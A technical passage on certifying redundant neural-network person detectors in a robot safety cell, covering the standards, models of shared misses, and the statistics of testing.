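Since the robot cell is meant to reach PL d in Category 3, the rule for standard components looks the most promising. Hauke and colleagues normally accept two channels as technologically diverse if they use different processors, because they assume that each processor's embedded software was written in a different development environment. They do not normally accept similar components from two manufacturers without further information, because both products may contain the same software, or even be the same hardware under two brand names.

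The assumption about development environments is weak for neural networks, because developers can train one network and install it on two quite different processors. The cell could then match the example of different processors even though both channels ran the same weights.

The relief also covers only software inside bought components. A manufacturer that trains its own detectors could use it for the camera's firmware but not for the networks. Hauke and colleagues note that even application software must meet the requirements for embedded software if it is written in a general-purpose language such as C. A manufacturer that buys two smart cameras with built-in person detection has a better argument, because the networks are then part of the components. But the rule is meant to excuse software errors that diversity has made much less likely to cause a dangerous failure, so an assessor should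 ask for evidence that this is true of the two networks.

The condition for PL e raises a similar difficulty because it requires different specifications. A trained network has no written specification of its behaviour in the usual sense. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the choice of training data and the penalty used in training take its place. On that view, two detectors trained on the same labelled images with the same penalty share a specification, even if their code and architecture differ. If annotators never drew boxes around people lying on the floor, both detectors learned from labels that leave those people out.

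Hauke and colleagues trace the one-level reduction for application software to clause 7.4.3 of IEC 61508-2, on combining elements to reach a required systematic capability. Systematic capability is the standard's grade, from 1 to 4, for how well an element is guarded against systematic failures. Under the clause, two elements of grade N can together count as grade N + 1 if a fault in one alone cannot defeat the safety function and the two are sufficiently independent. The designer must justify the independence with a common-cause analysis, and can gain only one grade this way. Because a manufacturer must prove that two detectors are independent before applying the clause, it cannot use the clause as that proof.

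The reliefs in the table come from the 2015 edition. A manufacturer working to the 2023 edition has to check them against that edition's revised software chapter before relying on them.

The relief only reduces how much software checking a qualifying manufacturer must do. At PL d, that checking includes analysing how data and control flow through the program. This analysis can find an image buffer that the program never refreshes, but it will not show that the network gives kneeling workers a score of 0.3.

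### Guidance on redundant AI components

TR 5469 deals with redundant networks directly. One technique it describes is N-version programming, in which developers train several models independently so that they are unlikely to fail on the same test cases. ISO/IEC recommends combining redundancy with diversity, and lists ways to achieve it:

- different development teams
- separate labelling rules
- different formulations of the problem
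- different training data
- different hardware
- different sensors
- different methods of self-checking
- different kinds of AI technology

Training the detectors separately does little by itself to meet the items on this list. If one team trained detectors A and B with the same images and labelling rules, the networks may differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. ISO/IEC notes that engineers measure diversity with many metrics, and leaves open whether those metrics are suitable for choosing which networks to combine.

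The passage in ISO/IEC most relevant to an assessor allows a manufacturer to argue analytically that redundant networks are free of common-cause failures. The argument should rest on verification and validation, and simulation should demonstrate that such failures are absent. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns what the networks do rather than how the cables are mounted. But simulation cannot show that no such failures exist. A million simulated approaches without a shared miss show only that shared misses are rare in the simulated scenes.

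ISO/IEC TR 5469 is more cautious in its guidance on statistical evaluation. It says that testing gives a confidence interval for an error rate, not a hard upper bound, and that the interval holds if the test data resemble the data in use. It also suggests including rare but high-impact events in the test data more often than they occur in practice. For the robot cell, that would mean testing with many more crouching and half-hidden people than appear in a normal shift. TR 5469 sets no acceptable rate of shared misses and has no equivalent of the 65-point threshold.

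Its annex on IEC 61508-3 also mentions several diverse networks that solve the same problem and vote on the answer, and describes common-cause analysis as appropriate for AI at system level. The annex formally covers only AI elements that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC regards models learned from data, including person detectors, as the main challenge for functional safety and treats them separately.

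ISO/IEC warns that crafted inputs (adversarial examples) generally carry over well between different network architectures, and that combining diverse models does not always give enough protection. It also advises manufacturers to consider who might attack and who would be hurt, since protection may be unnecessary if the only possible victims are the attackers. A worker who wears a patch to keep the robot running puts mainly himself at risk. But if a colleague gives him a patterned jacket without explaining it, the colleague is the attacker and the worker is the victim.

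Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that TR 5469 is purely informative, so it contains no requirements for manufacturers to meet, but that courts and other organisations still take such documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

A technical specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to its project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for architectures and methods for AI within a safety function, for use with the existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope is unchanged from the earlier document and includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 will contain example applications. Its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives 11 April 2026 as the closing date for comments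 on the committee draft. At this early stage, national bodies can still ask for substantial changes.

### Borrowing β for perception

A manufacturer might still propose using β for shared misses, and parts of the standards support the idea. ISO/TR 13849-3 treats PFH as the average frequency of unmet demands on the safety function, and a moving robot that fails to stop when a person walks up to it has left a demand unmet. The 1997 draft of Annex D includes design and specification mistakes among the causes of common-cause failure, although its method does not quantify them. IEC also accepts that another method may be preferable where data support a more accurate β. If the manufacturer had records of several thousand people missed by detector A, it could use the fraction that detector B also missed as β.

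*On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems* (Brando, Serra and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that redundant and diverse networks can help reconcile deep learning with functional safety requirements. This is a reason to install a second detector, but it does not give an assessor the fraction of misses the two will share.

One reason not to borrow β is IEC's own warning about software. Another is that the usual values come from judgements about cables, power supplies and temperature. Ladkin argues more broadly that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse, and that statistical evaluation, though possible in theory, remains controversial for safety software. If he is right, even a carefully measured fraction would not satisfy every assessor. His detailed criticism of TR 5469 matters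 less here because it concerns aircraft controllers that adjust themselves through feedback. Those controllers do not fit TR 5469's description of a model that an algorithm consults to make a prediction, whereas a person detector fits it fairly well.

Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 studies published between 2011 and 2018 and found none that focused on defence against common-cause failure. The studies focused mostly on properties such as correctness and fault tolerance.

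Part of this dispute is about what to call the fraction of A's misses that B shares. This fraction is the conditional miss rate, and a manufacturer can estimate it by testing both detectors on the same people. Calling it β is fine as long as nobody takes its value from a hardware checklist.

The wrong β can make the pair appear to meet a higher performance level than it does. Suppose each detector misses one approach in 200,000, and there are ten approaches an hour. With a borrowed β of 2 per cent, the pair would miss one approach in ten million, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is at the limit for PL d. If B in fact shares half of A's misses, the pair misses one approach in 400,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which meets only PL a.

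## Modelling the chance that both detectors miss at once

Two models from software engineering explain why the conditional miss rate is usually much higher than it would be if the detectors failed independently. Researchers developed them in the 1980s for programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification, but the mathematics also applies to separately trained networks.

### What the second detector is worth

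If detector A misses an approach with probability p and the conditional miss rate is c, then

P(both miss) = p·c

Adding B therefore reduces the number of missed people by a factor of 1/c. If the detectors' misses are independent, c equals B's overall miss rate, so if B misses one approach in 1,000, adding it reduces misses by a factor of 1,000. If B misses half of the approaches that A misses, the factor is 2.

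When one detector is better than the other, the fair comparison is between the pair and the better detector alone. Suppose A misses one approach in 1,000, B misses one in 100, and both miss one in 2,000. The pair cuts misses by a factor of 20 compared with B alone, but only by half compared with A alone.

The conditional miss rate also determines how reliable each detector must be. If the detectors' misses were independent, each could miss one approach in about 3,200 and the pair would still meet the PL d limit of one shared miss in ten million approaches. With a conditional miss rate of 50 per cent, each could miss only one in five million.

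### Why separately trained detectors miss the same people

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that separate development does not make failures independent. Its model starts from θ(x), the chance that a randomly developed version fails on input x. In the robot cell, a version is one trained detector and an input is one whole approach, including the person's posture, clothing and movement. If the manufacturer repeated its training process 1,000 times and 300 of the resulting detectors missed a certain approach, θ for that approach would be about 0.3.

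The argument has three steps:

1. For a given approach x, detectors A and B each miss with probability θ(x). Because the manufacturer trained them separately, A's miss gives no further information about B, and both miss with probability θ(x)².
2. Some kinds of approach are more common than others. Averaging over all of them gives a miss rate of E[θ] for one detector and a shared miss rate of E[θ²] for two.
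3. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the rate at which both detectors would miss if their misses were independent. Since a variance cannot be negative, two detectors from the same process will on average miss together at least that often. The two rates are equal only if θ is the same for practically every approach, which would mean that a worker kneeling behind a pallet is no harder to detect than one standing in the open.

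Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so both would land tails with probability 0.25 if the tosses were independent. The actual probability is 0.26 because both coins are tossed under the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

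The model is optimistic because it assumes that the two developments have nothing in common beyond the task and the method. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that even supporters of diverse software might consider this an unattainable ideal. Detectors trained on the same labelled images do not meet this assumption, because they share any gaps in the labels.

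### Easy and hard approaches

Suppose 99 per cent of approaches are easy, with a miss rate of 0.001, and 1 per cent are hard, with a miss rate of 0.5. Then:

miss rate of one detector = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

shared miss rate = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.00250

If the two detectors missed people independently, their shared miss rate would be 0.00599², or 0.000036. The pair's shared miss rate is 0.00250, about 70 times as high. When detector A misses a person, detector B also misses that person 42 per cent of the time (0.00250/0.00599). Adding detector B therefore reduces the number of missed people by a factor of 2.4, rather than the 167 expected under independence.

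The conditional miss rate is so high because a miss by A is strong evidence that the approach was hard. Hard approaches are only 1 per cent of the total but account for 83 per cent of A's misses, and B misses half of them. In general:

c = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

The table shows how three improvements, each applied to both detectors, would change the result.

| Change | Misses by one detector per 100,000 approaches | Shared misses per 100,000 | Conditional miss rate | Benefit of B |
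|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 599 | 250 | 42% | 2.4 |
| Miss rate on easy approaches falls to 0.0001 | 510 | 250 | 49% | 2.0 |
| Hard approaches become half as common | 350 | 125 | 36% | 2.8 |
| Miss rate on hard approaches falls to 0.25 | 349 | 63 | 18% | 5.6 |

Improving the detectors on easy approaches makes each one more accurate but barely changes the number of shared misses. Halving both detectors' miss rates on hard approaches cuts shared misses by three quarters.

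Approaches labelled "hard" can still differ in difficulty. If every detector missed the same half of the hard approaches and none missed the other half, the average miss rate on hard approaches would still be 0.5, but there would be 500 shared misses per 100,000 approaches and the conditional miss rate would be 83 per cent. An assessor can therefore multiply the two detectors' miss rates within a class of test approaches only if the approaches in that class are about equally difficult.

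Littlewood and colleagues consider θ practically impossible to estimate for ordinary software, because doing so would require many separately written programs. Training a detector is easier to repeat than writing a program, so a manufacturer could estimate θ by training 20 detectors, running them on the same recorded approaches and counting how many miss each one. The estimate would apply only to that manufacturer's training process.

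### Detectors developed by different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance between the two detectors' miss probabilities is positive if the same approaches tend to be hard for both. It can be negative if the approaches that are hard for one detector are easy for the other, and the pair then misses fewer people than independence predicts.

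The rows below show the effect with the hard approaches split equally between crouching people and people in dim light. Each detector still has an overall miss rate of 0.00599 in every row.

| Pair of detectors | Shared misses per 100,000 approaches | Conditional miss rate | Benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss 90% of crouching people and 10% of people in dim light | 410 | 68% | 1.5 |
| Both miss 50% of each group | 250 | 42% | 2.4 |
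| A misses 90% of crouching people and 10% in dim light; B the reverse | 90 | 15% | 6.6 |
| A misses all crouching people and none in dim light; B the reverse | 0.1 | 0.02% | About 6,000 |

If the two detectors failed independently, they would both miss the same person in 3.6 of every 100,000 approaches. Even the pair with largely opposite weaknesses has 25 times as many shared misses, because both detectors still miss some of the same people in each group. Only the last pair has fewer shared misses than independence would predict.

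Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in one set of experimental programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call the case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They also warn that a different method can be a worse choice if it produces much less reliable versions, because a poor detector B may miss many of the people A misses even though its main weaknesses lie elsewhere.

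### Correlation between misses

Engineers often describe shared errors with a correlation coefficient, ρ, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 if two equally good detectors always miss the same people. For two detectors with the same miss rate p:

P(both miss) = ρ·p·(1 − p) + p²

Dividing by p gives the conditional miss rate:

c = ρ·(1 − p) + p

In the easy-and-hard example, ρ is 0.41. When misses are rare, c is close to ρ unless ρ is also tiny, so the benefit of the second detector is roughly 1/ρ. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, point out that a correlation of only 0.01 limits the benefit to a factor of about 100, no matter how reliable each network is. The small image classifiers they tested had correlations above 0.5.

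A pair performs nearly as well as independence predicts only if ρ is about as small as p. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating such a low correlation would take roughly as much test data as testing the pair directly. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid a long test of the pair by running a short test on each detector and then proving that they are independent.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

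The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately from one specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million further random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

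The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data.

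Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two angles that three points on a straight line can form. Knight and Leveson judged that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong, and θ represents this effect.

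Their counts also show how much pairs can differ. Program 8, written in Virginia, failed 323 times, and the table pairs it with four programs written in California.

| Second program | Its own failures | Failures shared with program 8 | Conditional failure rate | Benefit of second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 936 | 323 | 100% | None |
| 26 | 883 | 110 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 14 | 1,368 | 26 | 8% | 12 |
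| 12 | 427 | 1 | 0.3% | 323 |

If the programs failed independently, each of these pairs would be expected to share less than one failure. Programs 20 and 26 failed about equally often, but program 20 would have caught none of program 8's failures, while program 26 would have caught two thirds of them. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the programs' individual failure rates, or from knowing that students at different universities wrote them.

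The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller formulas give averages over all the versions a team might have produced. A robot cell contains one particular pair, whose weights the manufacturer has frozen. Littlewood and colleagues show that a similar formula holds for two known versions:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + covariance of their misses

The covariance here depends on which approaches these two detectors miss, so an assessor needs test results for the installed pair.

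Those results may also stop being valid when the manufacturer retrains a detector. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes retraining a network that classifies computer traffic as clean or malicious. Its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but of 170,603 test items, it got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. If retraining detector A makes it start missing people whom B already misses, the pair can become worse even as A improves.

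### The dispute and the case for diversity

The experiment drew criticism from supporters of N-version programming, which in its original form has a voter compare the outputs of separately written programs. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

Knight and Leveson used students, who may not be typical of professional programmers. Their original paper addressed this objection by noting that the program written by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Shape of Code suggests that using students may explain the high error rate, since later studies found lower ones, but notes that other researchers also observed shared failures.

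*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students, all given the same specification. Shape of Code reports that the agents wrote 23 programs in each of three languages, and compares the number of tests in which at least two programs failed with the number expected if the programs failed independently.

| Programs | Expected | Observed |
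|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal (2026) | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python (2026) | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust (2026) | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' programs did, but much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The observed counts are nearly identical in the three languages, as we would expect if the same few hundred inputs were hard in all of them.

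A second version can be worthwhile even if its failures are not independent of the first's, as long as the two rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, although they advised against using it where lives are at stake until there was more evidence. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs into groups of three that decide by majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Ron and colleagues also found an average improvement.

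Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that diverse software usually reduces failures by a factor of 10 to 100, based on Knight and Leveson's data and a study of programs from a competition with many thousands of entrants. With two channels, this means that when the first fails, the second also fails 1 to 10 per cent of the time, much less than the 42 per cent in the easy-and-hard example. These figures are averages, however, and some of Knight and Leveson's groups of three programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70 per cent of the first one's failures, a reduction by a factor of only about 3.

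### Models for machine-learned versions

Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019), adapts these ideas to trained models and adds the possibility that each model receives a different image of the same scene. The approach uses two quantities:

- **Overlap, α.** The number of inputs on which both models err, divided by the number on which the better model errs. This is the conditional miss rate when both detectors see the same image.
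- **Repeat rate, r.** The chance that a model errs on a second image of a scene, given that it erred on the first. Machida's symbol for this is β, but it has nothing to do with the beta factor for hardware.

For models with the same error rate p, the chance that both channels err is:

| Arrangement | Chance that both err |
|---|---|
| Two models, one image | α·p |
| One model, two images | r·p |
| Two models, two images | About r·α·p when errors are rare |

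The robot cell has two models and two images. If α is 0.42 and the side-by-side cameras give a repeat rate of 0.9, the small difference in viewpoint reduces the conditional miss rate only from 42 to 38 per cent.

Multiplying r by α assumes that an image that still fools A from the second viewpoint is no harder for B than any other image that fools A. This is probably too optimistic, because someone A would miss from both viewpoints is likely to be unusually hard to detect. B's chance of missing that person should therefore be higher than α.

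Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (2019) reports an experiment with 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A neural network misread 109 of them, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, misread 293. Both misread 82 of the same images, but only about three shared errors would be expected if the errors were independent. The overlap was therefore 0.75 of the network's errors, and adding the random forest could reduce errors by a factor of only 1.3. Reading digits is much simpler than finding people, so this value does not carry over to a robot cell, but the experiment shows that a different algorithm can still share most of the network's errors.

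Machida also calculated that a majority vote between the network, the random forest and a third type of model was 98.07 per cent accurate. The network alone was 98.91 per cent accurate; the vote did worse because the two weaker models sometimes outvoted the network when it was right. The robot cell avoids this problem because either detector can stop the robot. If a manufacturer tried to reduce false stops by adding a third detector and requiring two of the three to agree, the system might miss more people than its best detector would alone.

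### Why a crafted input falls outside the average

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive randomly and independently, and that the mix of inputs stays the same, but someone who prints an adversarial patch chooses the input.

If nobody wore a particular pattern during testing, the measured shared miss rate does not account for it, even though the pattern could hide its wearer from both detectors every time. Once a worker puts on a jacket with that pattern, it is present every time the worker approaches. At ten approaches an hour, a pattern that hides the worker from both detectors half the time would cause about 40 shared misses in an eight-hour shift, far more than PL d allows.

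An attacker who has access to detector A can choose a pattern that A misses. A's low miss rate on ordinary approaches then offers no protection, whether it is one person in 1,000 or one in a million, and the chance of a shared miss depends mainly on how often the pattern also fools B. If the pattern hides its wearer from A in 90 per cent of approaches, and B misses 30 per cent of those, both detectors miss the wearer in 27 per cent of approaches.

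To average the chance of a joint miss over both ordinary and crafted inputs, an assessor would have to estimate how often someone will wear a pattern that fools both detectors. The assessor cannot get this estimate from records of normal operation, because the frequency depends on what people decide to do once they know a pattern works.

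## Measuring shared misses on ordinary and difficult scenes

The conditional miss rate, which is how often detector B misses a person that detector A has missed, is specific to each pair of detectors, so a manufacturer can measure it only by running both on the same people. Only the approaches that detector A misses count toward this rate, and these are rare when the detector is good.

### Approaches instead of pictures

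Suppose the cameras take ten pictures during each approach while there is still time to stop the robot, and detector A misses the person in 30 per cent of all pictures. If the misses were independent, A would miss the person in all ten pictures in about six approaches per million. If A instead missed certain people in every picture and everyone else in none, the same miss rate per picture would lead it to miss the person in 30 per cent of approaches.

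*Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a detector finds three of four people in each of several nearly identical images but misses a different person each time. The article treats this inconsistency as a fault because engineers can trace a repeated error more easily than a changing one. For the robot cell, changing errors are safer because one timely report is enough to stop the robot.

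The number of missed pictures that counts as a missed approach depends on the machine. In a road scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. For the robot cell, the limit follows from the stopping time and the controller's rule for stopping. If the controller stops the robot only after three reports in a row, to avoid false stops, a single report does not count as a detection in the test either.

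Approaches can also be nearly identical. If one worker walks past the same pallet 1,000 times in the same jacket, the test has covered little more than one scene. For driving, Gottschalk and colleagues assume that pictures taken within a metre of each other are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres. But a fixed camera has the same background all day. The test therefore needs many people, days and floor layouts, and the statistical analysis should treat one person's approaches on one day as a group.

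### Choosing the difficult approaches

ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests testing rare events more often than they occur in practice. To do this for difficult approaches, the manufacturer first divides approaches into groups, called strata. Sensible criteria for the division are posture, occlusion, clothing, lighting and distance.

Road research helps with several of these choices. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) criticises earlier tests for defining occlusion loosely, and compares seven detectors at occlusion levels from 0 to 99 per cent. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts missed pedestrians by what hides them, since another person and a parked car may cause different errors. It also counts pedestrians that the standard subsets of CityPersons, a public collection of street scenes, wrongly exclude. A manufacturer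 should check that its scoring software does not discard the partly hidden people the test is meant to include.

Posture and orientation affect detection even when nothing hides the person. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found significantly higher miss rates for pedestrians with their legs together than for those in mid-stride, and for people seen from the side than for those seen from the front or back. A worker standing still at a bench, side-on to the cameras, could be harder to detect than one walking towards the robot.

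The right strata also depend on the sensor. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance affected camera detectors more than lidar detectors, which measure range with laser light. Whether the person was moving affected the lidar detectors more, and they did worse with people who were standing, sitting or lying. The manufacturer would need to add strata for motionless people if it replaced camera B with a lidar.

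### Knowing who was there

When both detectors miss a person, neither leaves a record. The test therefore needs another way to establish that someone was there, such as a scripted approach or a light curtain that logs everyone who crosses the boundary. The manufacturer can then record from both cameras at once and run the installed versions of the two networks on the recordings.

Labels drawn by hand are not accurate enough on their own. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) looks for pedestrians missing from the original labels of KITTI, a public driving dataset. A check of the corrected labels, which contained 377 boxes, found two pedestrians still unlabelled, a miss rate of about 0.5 per cent. Three of the boxes were judged not to contain a pedestrian.

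These are good labels, but detector A misses only 0.1 per cent of approaches in the running example, so even rare labelling errors can distort the count of shared misses. If the annotators overlook a person whom both detectors also miss, that shared miss goes uncounted. Labelling a coat stand as a person adds a false shared miss when both detectors correctly ignore it. Someone should therefore check the recording of every apparent shared miss, and use the boundary log to find people whom the annotators overlooked.

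### Filling in the table

Suppose the manufacturer tests the pair on 4,000 difficult approaches. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | B reports the person | B misses the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reports the person | 3,650 | 150 | 3,800 |
| A misses the person | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 3,760 | 240 | 4,000 |

The conditional miss rate comes from the row in which A misses the person:

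c = 90/200 = 45 per cent

If the approaches are independent, the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is 38 to 52 per cent. Its width depends on A's 200 misses and hardly at all on the 4,000 approaches. If A had missed only 20 people and B nine of them, the estimate would still be 45 per cent, but the interval would run from 26 to 66 per cent.

If the misses were independent, the detectors would share about 12 (4,000 × 0.05 × 0.06). They share 90, so a test of this size is large enough to reject independence. A is the better detector, and adding B reduces the number of missed people from 200 to 90, a factor of 2.2.

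The 45 per cent applies to a test full of difficult approaches, not to a working day. To estimate the rate in the factory, the manufacturer has to weight each type of approach by how often it occurs there. The next table divides the same 4,000 approaches into three groups and adds 6,000 easy ones.

| Approach | Share in the factory | Tested | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Shared misses per 100,000 factory approaches |
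|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, in full view, good light | 95% | 6,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dim light | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Legs hidden | 2.5% | 2,000 | 80 | 100 | 32 | 40 |
| Crouching or lying | 0.5% | 1,000 | 100 | 110 | 52 | 26 |
| Total | 100% | 10,000 | 206 | 246 | 90 | 78 |

With the same weights, A alone would miss 285 people per 100,000 approaches. B would also miss 78 of them, so the conditional miss rate in the factory is 78/285, or 27 per cent, and adding B reduces misses by a factor of 3.7. Without the weights, the manufacturer would have calculated a rate of 90/206, or 44 per cent.

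The easy approaches add nothing to the estimate because 6,000 tests produced no shared miss, but their true rate could still be as high as one in 2,000. That would add another 48 shared misses per 100,000 factory approaches. The share of approaches in each group is also an estimate. If workers crouch near the robot twice as often as the manufacturer assumed, that group contributes 52 shared misses instead of 26.

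### How much testing a low rate requires

The figure of one in 2,000 comes from a rule for tests in which nothing goes wrong. If the true shared miss rate is p, the probability of seeing no shared miss in n independent approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a 5 per cent chance of such a clean result is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

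For 99.99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 9.2. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the pair meets the PL d limit of one shared miss in ten million approaches, the manufacturer would need 30 million approaches without a shared miss. At ten approaches an hour around the clock, one cell would take about 340 years and 1,000 cells about four months. If one shared miss occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 47 million approaches.

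Testing more crouching workers does not avoid this problem. The easy group makes up 95 per cent of factory approaches, so a test would need about 28 million easy approaches without a shared miss just to show that this group stays within the limit. Covering every combination of conditions would also take a lot of testing. Three levels for each of the five factors give 243 combinations. Running 300 approaches in each without a shared miss would take 72,900 approaches, and would show only that the shared miss rate in any one combination is at most 1 per cent.

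Independence would make testing far cheaper. Each detector could then miss one approach in about 3,200, and by the method in Gottschalk and colleagues a clean test of roughly 11,700 approaches per detector would be enough. (Their method splits the 5 per cent risk of error between the two tests.) But the manufacturer would first have to show that the correlation between misses is no larger than about one in 3,200. The standard error of an estimated correlation is about 1/√n when the true value is zero, so at 95 per cent confidence:

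1.645/√n ≤ 1/3,200, so n is about 27 million

This number is nearly the same as before, for the same reason. Even two independent detectors would share only about three misses in 27 million approaches, so any test of their independence depends on a few events.

Gottschalk and colleagues apply this reasoning to automated driving. Under their most favourable assumptions, directly proving that a perception system is much safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames, which would cost more than €1 trillion to label. Two independent systems would reduce this to about 52 million frames. With a correlation of 0.01 between the systems, the number rises to 37 billion.

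In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) try to establish independence with less effort. Their design for freight trains pairs a neural network with conventional image processing, although they also allow two differently trained networks. For each test image, they would identify the pixels that mattered most to each channel's decision and apply a chi-squared test, which checks whether two variables are related. If the test finds no dependence, they multiply the channels' miss rates. Two channels that each miss 4 per cent of obstacles then form a module that misses 0.16 per cent. Three such modules together have a hazard rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well below the limit of 10⁻⁷.

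The argument is weak where it infers independent misses from reliance on different pixels. Two channels can rely on different parts of an image and still both fail in dim light. A test can also fail to detect dependence that exists, especially when misses are rare. The result is very sensitive to the assumption that misses are independent. If the second module missed half of the obstacles that the first missed, and the third missed half of those that both had missed, the hazard rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 300 times the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues present no paired results that would rule this out.

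Berk (2017) allows for dependent errors when calculating how many test drives a set of redundant vehicle sensors needs. This is a sounder basis for planning a test than assuming independence, but the dependence still has to be estimated from data.

### Correlated errors in small image classifiers

The most systematic measurements come from image classifiers, which label a whole picture and do not have to find people in it. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or to sort tiny colour photographs into ten classes, such as animals and vehicles. The two networks in a pair had the same or separate training images, the same or different architectures, and the same or different methods of setting the starting weights. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

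Only the training images made a clear difference. In the table, the last column is calculated from the published correlations and accuracies.

| Task | Training images | Correlation of errors | Average accuracy | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 0.71 | 91% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 6.4% |
| Photographs | Same | 0.73–0.74 | 72% | 23% |
| Photographs | Separate | 0.65–0.66 | 66% | 26% |

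Using a different architecture or different starting weights changed the correlation by at most 0.01. For the robot cell, this weakens the case for the easiest way to add diversity, which is to train a second network architecture on the first detector's images.

Training the networks on separate images made their errors less correlated but also made the networks less accurate, although Gottschalk and colleagues say they gave every network the same amount of data. The two effects cancelled out on letters, but on photographs the pair trained on separate images was wrong together more often. Assessors should therefore compare how often both detectors in a pair miss the same person, because a pair with less correlated errors can still be less safe.

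Gottschalk and colleagues also tested whether errors are independent among images of similar difficulty. They sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation fell to about 0.25 for networks trained on separate images, still too high for independence. In the groups where the networks were most certain, it was close to 1, so when one network made a confident mistake, the other nearly always did too. Wrong labels in the test set could produce the same pattern, because both networks would be marked wrong for confidently giving the right answer. If the effect is real, the factory detectors might share nearly all of their few misses on easy approaches.

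Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, provide some evidence that more accurate networks than these still share many of their errors. They tested five versions of two small network designs on 10,000 handwritten digits. The three convolutional versions, which scan an image with small filters, each misread fewer than 50 digits. Two of them misread 42 and 49 digits, and the published rates imply that 24 of these were the same. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be less than one digit. The conditional error rate, which is the share of the better network's misread digits that the weaker one also misread, is 57 per cent for this pair, with a confidence interval of 42 to 71 per cent. Across all ten pairs, it ranges from 57 to 83 per cent.

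### Training networks to make different errors

If separately trained networks share errors, a manufacturer could train them together and penalise shared mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty that grows when one network assigns a high probability to a wrong answer that the other chose. They then varied the penalty's weight when training on letters.

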